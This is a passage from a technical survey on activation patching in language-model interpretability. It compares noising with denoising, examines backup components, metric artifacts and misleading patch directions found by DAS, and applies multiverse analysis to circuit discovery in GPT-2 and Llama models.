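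The results of denoising also depend on the corrupted prompt. If the experimenter replaces only "Nobel", "Peace" is still in the prompt, and restoring the head alone brings back "Prize". If the experimenter replaces only "Peace", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching in either direction misses it. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising typically has low sensitivity and noising has high sensitivity. They recommend narrow changes to the prompt partly because these make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

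### How often the two directions agree

Zhang and Nanda used only denoising in their 2023 experiments and left open how the results would compare with noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since patched every attention head in both directions. They ranked the heads by their average effect across prompts in each direction, then compared the two rankings. The figures below are for GPT-2 small, and a correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

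| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | the year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | new names, none repeated | 0.509 |

The correlation for a gender-bias task fell in between, at 0.603. Larger models gave even lower correlations on the tasks in the last two rows. The two rankings had little in common for GPT-2 medium on IOI, where the correlation was 0.15, or for GPT-2 XL on greater-than, where it was 0.10.

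Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the two prompts are. They prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the metric curves as a function of the residual stream. The first two are small when the prompts are similar. When they moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted activations, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

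The high correlations may have a second, less reassuring cause, which is that prompt pairs may appear in both orders. For example, copying an activation from "John and Mary ... Mary" into "John and Mary ... John" is noising if the second of these is the clean prompt. If we call the first one clean instead and reverse the sign of the logit difference, the same patched run is denoising. In a dataset that contains every pair in both orders, the average effects of noising and denoising are therefore equal by construction, even if individual pairs have large interactions. In a dataset that mixes the orders without balancing them exactly, the averages would be close.

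*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses this equivalence. The study denoises 160 prompt pairs in both directions, from short-term to long-term choices and the reverse, and notes that this gives the same results as noising and denoising in one direction. It reports the two directions separately because the model may handle the two choices differently. Experimenters with mirror-image prompts should also report them separately, because an average would hide any disagreement between the directions and so would not count as a sensitivity analysis.

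Compiled models are a poor place to test whether patching results depend on direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs compiled with Tracr and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A patching method that does well on such programs may still depend heavily on direction in a trained model.

### Each direction finds a different half of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit shows which heads change rank when the patch is reversed. The effects below are measured in logit difference and averaged over 1,000 pairs. In the corrupted prompts, all names are new and none is repeated. A positive value means the head pushes the output towards "Mary".

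| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The three name movers are the top three of all 144 heads under denoising. Under noising, they rank 12th, 142nd and 10th, while heads 8.6 and 5.5 rank first and second. An experimenter who ran only denoising would find the heads that write the answer but miss most of those that determine which name to write. With only noising, the name movers would look minor, and one of them, 9.6, would look harmful.

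The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads behave like inputs to an AND gate. Restoring one of them has no effect when the corrupted sentence has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. This is probably also why Zhang and Nanda missed the S-inhibition heads when they replaced "Mary".

Choosing prompts on which the two directions agree does not solve this, because both rankings can miss the same heads. When the two names only swap roles, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, but one of them, head 5.5, ranks second with new names.

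### Backup components

Noising can also understate a component's importance because other parts of the model make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in 2022, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named the phenomenon. That study ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and added up the resulting changes in later layers' direct contributions to the output. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation it found was about 70% of the lost effect.

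A backup of that strength fits the two-component model with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.7 and *c* = −0.7. Noising the primary component A has an effect of 0.3, while denoising it has an effect of 1. Denoising the backup B has an effect of 0.7, but noising it has no effect because A still produces the full output, so an experiment that only used noising would miss B.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) makes the same calculation for single heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3, which is 60% of the head's direct contribution.

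The compensation can be stronger when several components fail together. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the average logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backup name movers as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects added together. To find backups, they measure how much a head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. This ranks a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is doing.

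Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers and have a negative interaction, as a backup should. For three of those four, however, the noising effect hardly changes when the name movers are ablated. Among heads that already help, 10.2 responds most clearly to this ablation. Its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its interaction is small. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model is clean, but not that the head backs up any particular component. Testing that requires ablating the suspected primary component and measuring the head again.

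A component that is always active can also look like a backup. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much self-repair comes from components that always push against the answer in proportion to the signal they receive. Removing the signal removes the opposition, and the output recovers. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four instruction-tuned models, moving one or two key neurons gradually from their clean values to their values on the opposite statement. The contributions of 68 of 81 downstream units changed roughly along a straight line, whereas a backup triggered by a failure should stay flat and then jump. Of those 68 units, 52 pushed against the answer in this way. All 81 units had weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for the rest of the model.

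The two explanations, a counterweight and a backup, predict different results when the patch runs the other way. Suppose a component adds 1 to the score and a later counterweight subtracts 70% of whatever that component adds. Noising and denoising then both show an effect of 0.3, because the counterweight also responds to the restored signal. If a backup instead replaces 70% of the component's contribution when it is missing, noising shows 0.3 and denoising shows 1. A proportional counterweight therefore hides part of the component's effect in both directions and doesn't by itself create a gap between them.

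Both mechanisms seem to be involved in the IOI circuit. Negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the clean run but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are ablated. This change of 1.52 is larger than that of any backup head, the largest being 0.60. Negative name movers may also explain part of the gap at 9.9. They attend to "Mary", which is absent from the corrupted sentence, so they may counteract 9.9 much less when it is restored there than they do in the clean run.

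Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for telling animate from inanimate things, then searched the remaining connections again. The best new circuits recovered almost nothing in any of the four models. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

### Interactions that come from the metric

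Noising and denoising can give different results even when the effects of two components add up. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and restoring component A or B adds 3 to the logit difference whether or not the other is restored. The table shows the effect of patching A in two such models, which differ only in their starting logit difference.

| Logit difference with neither, one and both clean | Denoising A, by probability | Noising A, by probability | Denoising A, by accuracy | Noising A, by accuracy |
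|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −1, 2 | +25 points | −61 points | no change | right to wrong |
| −1, 2, 5 | +61 points | −11 points | wrong to right | no change |

Every effect is 3 when measured by logit difference, and the interaction is zero. Accuracy makes the first row look like a perfect AND gate and the second like a perfect OR gate. Probability is not linear in the logits, so it also shows a false interaction, though a weaker one. Experimenters should therefore compute the gap by logit difference before describing two components as cooperating or redundant.

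Logit difference does not remove every such effect, because the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, and later layers also respond non-linearly. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that the final rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they measured.

### Using the disagreement to sort connections

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify edges by whether noising, denoising or both find them. They find one circuit by noising and another of equal size by denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND edges, those only in the denoising circuit as OR edges, and those in both as additive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how circuits change during further training, uses the same classification.

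Chen and colleagues checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that lead into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, while removing two additive edges did much more than removing one. The AND edges also tended to come from heads with different roles and the OR edges from heads with the same role, as expected if AND edges cooperate and OR edges are redundant. However, the researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which is not linear in the logits, so some of the labels may be a result of the metric. Circuit size can also affect the labels, because additive edges look like AND edges if the denoising circuit omits them for being much smaller than the noising circuit.

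OR gates may also explain some of the instability in automatically discovered circuits. A search that removes one edge at a time can drop either input of an OR gate but must then keep the other, so the result depends on the order of the search. When Chen and colleagues combined both patching directions, circuits from different random seeds resembled each other more. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found with ACDC, the average difference between two circuits shrank only slightly, by about 22 edges.

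On the IOI, greater-than and agreement tasks, circuits found by noising alone were about as faithful as those found with both directions, and circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful. However, the comparison favours noising because the faithfulness test uses the same condition under which noising selects edges. The test runs the model on a clean prompt, keeps the circuit clean and corrupts everything else.

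### Four tests of a whole circuit

Each combination of patching direction and component set gives a different test, and the four tests detect different omissions. An omission occurs, for example, when the behaviour depends on components A and B but the proposed circuit contains only A.

| Test | Patch | Expected result | B missing from an AND gate | B missing from an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
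| Destroy performance | corrupt the circuit in the clean run | behaviour disappears | pass | fail |
| Maintain performance | corrupt everything else in the clean run | behaviour remains | fail | pass |
| Restore performance | restore the circuit in the corrupted run | behaviour returns | fail | pass |
| Maintain failure | restore everything else in the corrupted run | behaviour stays absent | pass | fail |

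The usual faithfulness test is the second, and it can't detect a missing backup. The first or the fourth can.

In this small example the tests form two pairs with identical results, but in a real model the results within a pair can differ, because components that the experimenter doesn't overwrite recompute their outputs. For example, if someone proposes that the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit consists of the neuron alone, restoring the neuron restores performance. Corrupting everything else reveals the mistake, because the neuron then receives the wrong words. If someone proposes the head alone, corrupting it destroys performance as expected. But restoring everything else also restores the neuron, so the model predicts "Prize" again and the proposal fails the maintain-failure test.

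A strong result on the first test can also be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they corrupted the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but by only 3.68 when they corrupted all 144 heads. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. Whether those heads favor "Mary" depends on whether the circuit is intact, so no single number describes their contribution.

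### What agreement and disagreement support

The table assumes that the experimenter has measured both effects by logit difference and on the same pairs of prompts.

| Noising effect | Denoising effect | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | similar | the component matters whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted | which earlier components supply its information |
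| large | near zero | the behaviour needs the component, which depends on other clean activations | whether its partner is another component or a word missing from the corrupted prompt |
| near zero | large | the component carries enough information to produce the behaviour | whether a backup, a duplicate or weaker opposition hides its loss |
| one sign | the opposite sign | the component's role depends on the rest of the model | which other components reverse it |
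| near zero | near zero | the component has little effect by itself on these prompts | whether it matters as part of a group |

A component may still matter even if patching it has no effect in either direction. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three heads. Corrupting one head in the clean run leaves two intact, so the behaviour persists. Restoring one head in the corrupted run isn't enough to bring the behaviour back. Each head therefore appears irrelevant when patched alone, but patching them in pairs would show that the behaviour depends on them.

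## Does the result change with the activation-space direction that is patched?

Patching along one vector can change the model's answer while patching along another does nothing, even if both vectors separate the prompts equally well. A successful patch also does not prove that the model normally uses the vector, because an automatic search can find vectors that work by activating parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary prompts. Nobody yet knows how often this happens in models that researchers have not altered to make it happen.

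### Choosing the vector

A patch along a unit vector *v* adds ((*a*′ − *a*) · *v*) *v* to the activation *a*, which replaces only the component of *a* along *v*. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this directional activation patching and compares it to patching a single neuron after rotating the coordinates.

Suppose we want the vector that encodes whether a noun is singular or plural. There are several common ways to choose it:

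| Method | Resulting vector |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | the average plural activation minus the average singular one |
| Linear probe | the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart |
| First principal component | the line along which the activations vary most |
| Gradient | the direction to which some later quantity is most sensitive |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | the vector whose patch best produces the intended answer |

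The first three methods use only the activations, while DAS also uses the model's output. It patches many pairs of prompts along a trial vector, compares the model's answers with those expected if only the feature had changed, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then tests the vector on new pairs by measuring the interchange accuracy, which is the share of patches that produce the intended answer.

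### Equal separation, unequal effects

A vector separates the prompts if their activations differ along it. Patching along that vector changes the output only if later layers respond to the change. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both are −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural nouns, and the output equals the second coordinate. Every vector below separates the two groups perfectly. Each patch goes from the plural activation (1, 1) into the singular activation (−1, −1).

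| Vector | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.38, 0.92) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The difference of means and the first principal component both give the third vector, and the gradient gives the second. Training a probe could give any of the four. A search for the largest output would find the fourth. Patching along it has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, and produces an activation that no prompt produces.

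### A patch through a dormant coordinate

Makelov and colleagues showed that a search for a direction can also succeed in a component that plays no part in the behaviour. Suppose the component's first coordinate is −1 or 1 depending on the prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 on every prompt, but changing it would change the output. They call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

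We now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its dot product with *v* is √2. The patch therefore adds √2*v* = (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has on real prompts.

Patching either coordinate alone doesn't have this effect. Patching along the first gives (1, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as (−1, 0). Patching along the second changes nothing, because both activations are 0 there. Copying the whole activation also gives (1, 0), so the output doesn't change. For a vector at angle α to the first coordinate, the patch changes the second coordinate by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. An optimiser would therefore mix the two directions equally.

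MLP layers have many directions that could form such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer expands its input from 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations, then multiplies these by a matrix that reduces them to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output. If the layer's input carries a feature, some of those dimensions will usually vary with it. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading vector in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature through the residual stream.

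### Name position in the IOI task

Makelov and colleagues looked for a vector that encodes whether the right answer, "Mary", is the first or second name in an IOI sentence. The S-inhibition heads write this signal in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers read it in layers 9 and 10. The MLP in layer 8 is a good place to look for a false positive because Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

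The researchers ran DAS at the last token, once on that MLP's hidden activations and once on the residual stream after layer 8. They also computed the residual-stream direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template absent from training. Patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch makes the model prefer "John". The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference, and how often the model then answered "John".

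| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS vector in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS vector in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient vector in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

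The MLP vector lost most of its effect when the part that cannot change the layer's output was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly improved the model's performance. The residual-stream vector kept nearly all of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so "disconnected" in that row means having no direct effect on the three name movers. The S-inhibition heads were also the only components whose contribution along the residual-stream vector depended on the order of the names.

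In the residual stream, the result still depended on the method used to find the direction. The DAS and gradient vectors were similar, with a cosine of 0.78 compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors, but patching along the DAS vector changed far more answers. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the DAS vector also influences heads other than the three name movers.

In another test, the researchers gave the MLP random weights and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. DAS found a vector with an even larger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must come mainly from the layer's place in the network. The problem also occurs with higher-dimensional patches. A 100-dimensional patch in the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%, but patching its connected and disconnected parts separately lowered it by only 17%.

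### Factual recall and fact editing

The same pattern appeared with facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts from eight relations and trained one vector for each pair to change the model's answer, such as making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patches along these vectors often succeeded, but they stopped working when the disconnected part of each vector was removed. Copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

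This may explain why ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing a fact by changing one MLP layer's weights, can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues built interventions along a single vector that closely matched ROME edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, the interventions raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

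### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the results as facts about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix maps to zero, and nothing in training prevents this, so a vector that really carries a feature may also have a large disconnected part.

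Wu and colleagues' main evidence is a small network from Makelov and colleagues' original paper. For an input *x*, the network's hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as the faithful direction. Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patch from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1. This raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching with the full vector raises it to 5. The faithful direction loses 80% of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, so it counts as an illusion under the test.

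That figure holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and they expect this to make the loss larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, because the rescaled vector gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the test with rescaling, because the network has a single output number and the connected part of every vector therefore points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice the share that the faithful direction keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network. This failure may not occur in an MLP layer with 768 outputs, where connected parts can point in many directions.

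Makelov and colleagues show that the misleading direction of the small network looks faithful in rotated coordinates. Their argument for an illusion in GPT-2 depends on treating heads and MLP layers as meaningful units. They concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, and that a patch could separate them, but they find this unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in so many layers.

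Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the IOI effect. They interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher values, such as about 85% on a reasoning task in Alpaca. They note that a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. However, the average logit difference in these IOI sentences was about 3.3, so a 47% fall is roughly 1.5, compared with 0.01 in their example. Makelov and colleagues argue that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer.

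The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. A vector trained and tested on the same pair of facts may encode nothing more general than "return this answer". Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI vectors, which worked on new names and a new template.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got nearly the same accuracies, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups therefore agree that the MLP result doesn't reveal the mechanism, but Wu and colleagues would discard it because the accuracy is low, and Makelov and colleagues because the effect depends on a disconnected part. The difference matters if a misleading vector can reach high accuracy.

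### Activations outside the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that patching along vectors commonly produces activations unlike any the model produces without intervention. This happened with both DAS and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference of means to the activation. They regard the divergence as harmless when it does not affect later computation, and as pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

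A patch direction computed without an optimiser, such as a difference of means, can also change the answer through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. In one paper's example, inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One later neuron adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and outputs the result if it is positive. Its output is 0 for all four natural activations. Adding the difference of means to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and an output of 0.5, which alone makes the network answer A. Adding the same vector to the second B activation also changes the answer to A, but through a different neuron, which natural A inputs do use.

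### High accuracy through planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether DAS would exploit hidden pathways in real language models. They planted pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could influence the answer when a patch pushed later activations out of their usual range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find which patches depended on them. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

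The second and third columns below show the share of successful DAS patches in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference. The last two columns describe a restricted search, which could not use the ordinary DAS vector or the 32 largest principal components. The ranges cover the three kinds of pathway that push single neurons outside their usual range.

| Model | Pronouns | Agreement | Restricted search, pronouns: success rate | Share through pathways |
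|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, DAS succeeded on 87% to 91% of examples, but mostly through the wrong mechanism. High interchange accuracy therefore doesn't rule out the problem Makelov and colleagues described. These patches were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as a safer place to search. It is safer in that no earlier component can bypass it at that token, but a patch there can still activate dormant neurons in later layers.

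The planted pathways were deliberately easy to exploit, so the shares show that DAS can exploit such pathways, not how often it does so in unmodified models. To test unmodified models, Liu and Chen reran successful patches while forcing every later neuron they monitored to stay within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. They counted a patch as suspicious if this restriction removed more than a typical natural logit difference. At most 0.8% of successes with ordinary DAS, mean-difference patching or full patching were suspicious.

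In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when Liu and Chen excluded only the ordinary DAS vector and the largest principal component. None of the 2,232 successes was suspicious, which suggests that several different vectors can carry the same usable signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 agreement successes under the same restriction were suspicious. Liu and Chen call these suspicious cases candidates because later layers may react to the restriction on neurons and exaggerate the loss.

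In models with planted pathways, the test detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The low rates in unmodified models therefore don't rule out hidden pathways activated by unusual combinations.

### Checking a chosen vector

Comparing several estimates of *v* is a useful start. If the difference of means, a probe and DAS give similar vectors with similar effects, the result doesn't depend on one method. If the vectors are similar but the effects differ, as with the two residual-stream vectors in the IOI task, the evidence for the location is stronger than the evidence for the effect's size. Different vectors with similar effects don't by themselves show that one is wrong, because the signal may be spread over many directions.

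Random vectors are a weak control for patching along a chosen vector. Although all patching vectors have length one, patching along a random one in 768 dimensions typically moves the activation by only about 4% of the distance between the two prompts' activations, so it may have no effect simply because the change is so small. A fairer control moves the activation as far as the chosen vector does. When the experimenter adds vectors instead of patching along them, using vectors of equal length ensures this.

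Testing on held-out prompts helps detect overfitting. Makelov and colleagues found that vectors trained on only two names worked much better on those names than on others. Held-out prompts don't show whether a patch works through a dormant pathway, though, since the misleading MLP vector also worked on a new template.

Copying the whole component and splitting *v* are better tests for that. A strong effect along *v* with no effect from the whole component suggests either a dormant direction or two signals that normally cancel. If the effect also disappears when the disconnected part of *v* is removed, *v* is poor evidence that the model uses the component in this way. The split is exact for an MLP's hidden activations, but in the residual stream it depends on which later components the experimenter considers relevant.

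Measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones can mislead. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that patched activations tended to lie closer to natural ones when the patch succeeded through a planted pathway than when it succeeded genuinely. A small change can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger one. Checking later layers works better, and an experimenter can build that check into the search. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for unusual activity in later MLP layers. For the same three kinds of pathway, this cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem in the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

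## What happens when several choices are varied together?

When several choices are varied together, the resulting circuits can share almost no edges and lead to contradictory descriptions of the same model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 specifications of the IOI task and found that most pairs support different claims about GPT-2 small. However, much of the disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones, as the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges.

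### Why testing one choice at a time is not enough

A conclusion can hold when each choice is changed alone but fail when two are changed together. In Zhang and Nanda's test of factual recall, the last subject token mattered more than the middle ones when they replaced the subject and measured probability. This was still true when they used noise instead of replacing the subject, or logit difference instead of probability, but not when they made both changes.

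Both changes shrink the last token's lead, and together they reverse it. The effect of one choice can also depend on how another is set. For example, when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed negative head 11.10 using probability and token replacement, but detected it if they changed either the metric to logit difference or the corruption to noise. An experimenter who started from noise and logit difference could change each choice separately, find the head both times, and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

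With eight choices of two options each, changing one choice at a time covers 9 of the 256 specifications. The other 247 differ from the starting point in at least two choices.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for psychology, where researchers make many small decisions before they have a dataset to analyse. Its example was a study of 275 women, which had found that the relation between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (*p* = 0.012).

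To get that result, the original researchers had to decide, for instance, which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one person is single. Steegen and colleagues listed five such decisions with two to five options each, which gave 180 combinations. They dropped 60 as inconsistent and ran the remaining 120, of which only 7 gave a *p*-value below 0.05. The aim of such an analysis is to show how fragile a result is and which choices it depends on.

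Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, introduced a way to plot such results. The analyst lists the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, sorts their results by size, and marks underneath which options produced each one. A final step tests all the results jointly. Zhang and Nanda's four results on factual recall make a very small specification curve:

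| | Lowest | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token relative to middle tokens | 0.77 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 4.33 |
| Logit difference | ● | ● | | |
| Probability | | | ● | ● |
| Noise | ● | | ● | |
| Replaced subject | | ● | | ● |

In a plot, the numbers in the top row would form the curve. A flat curve means that the choices hardly affect the result. This curve rises steeply and crosses 1, the value at which the conclusion changes. Both marks for logit difference are at the low end and both marks for probability are at the high end, while the marks for noise and replacement alternate, so the metric matters more than the corruption in this example. Finding an interaction requires looking at two groups of rows together, because the marks for one choice may cluster only where another choice has a particular setting.

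Three of the four ratios are above 1, but this doesn't make it 75% likely that the last token matters more, because the share depends on which options the analyst lists. Adding a third metric that behaves like probability would raise the share without adding any evidence. Multiverse analyses in political science have the same problem at a larger scale. *IPMAN* (2026) discusses one with 3.6 billion specifications, and argues that current plots draw attention to the spread of estimates and make it hard to see which specifications produced them.

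The specifications must also answer the same question, as in any sensitivity analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) calls this condition essential. META-REP's *SMART App*, a tool for planning multiverse analyses, recommends including only options that are equally valid, test the same effect and estimate it with comparable precision. These conditions are hard to meet in patching because changing the replacement value can change the task.

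### Seven settings for one Llama model

Méloux and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The methods differ in how they estimate each edge's effect, how they combine the estimates across prompts (by sum or median) and what they substitute for the original activation. Two of the estimators are versions of EAP-IG. One moves the input gradually between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the other moves the internal activations. The "two-point" estimator averages the gradients at only those two prompts.

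The table lists each circuit's error (how often it disagrees with the full model) and its overlap with the "median circuit", which appears to be the most typical of the seven.

| Estimator, combination, replacement | Greater-than: error | Edges | Overlap | IOI: error | Edges | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 23 | 0.417 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 17 | 0.098 | 0.69 | 12 | 0.125 |
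| EAP-IG (inputs), median, corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.69 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 0.19 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 7 | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean for each position | 0.41 | 33 | 0.298 | 0.82 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.69 | 7 | 0.182 |
| Two-point, sum, corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 0.419 | 0.69 | 9 | 0.071 |

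For the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits have an error of 0.19 or 0.20, yet their overlap with the median circuit falls as low as 0.086. In that case, a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit share only 3 edges. The difference in size explains part of this, because circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't overlap by more than 0.36. For IOI, the lowest overlap is 0.071, or a single shared edge.

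The 10-edge circuit differs from the 28-edge one in two settings. Changing only the replacement, from the mean to the corrupted prompt, gives an overlap of 0.571. Also changing the combination rule, from sum to median, lowers the overlap to 0.086. The table has no row for the median rule with mean replacement, so we can't tell from it whether the two choices interact or whether the median rule alone would have lowered the overlap this much.

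Equal errors are also weaker evidence than they seem. On IOI, all seven circuits disagree with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explains its behaviour. Five have the same rounded error although they range from 3 to 12 edges, which may mean that the patched model gives much the same answers whichever few edges remain. Scoring an empty circuit would test this. The error also depends on the test as well as the circuit. The two IOI circuits with an overlap of 1.000 are identical but have errors of 0.69 and 0.82, presumably because Méloux and colleagues scored each with its own replacement value.

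Méloux and colleagues also varied five settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. They mapped the resulting circuits by similarity and found that no method's circuits consistently clustered together.

### A grid of 15,840 specifications

Mahale asks whether circuits could serve as evidence under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Such evidence would be of little use if two competent analysts with the same tool came to different conclusions. To test whether this could happen, Mahale varied seven choices in an IOI experiment on GPT-2 small. All the options came from published implementations, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

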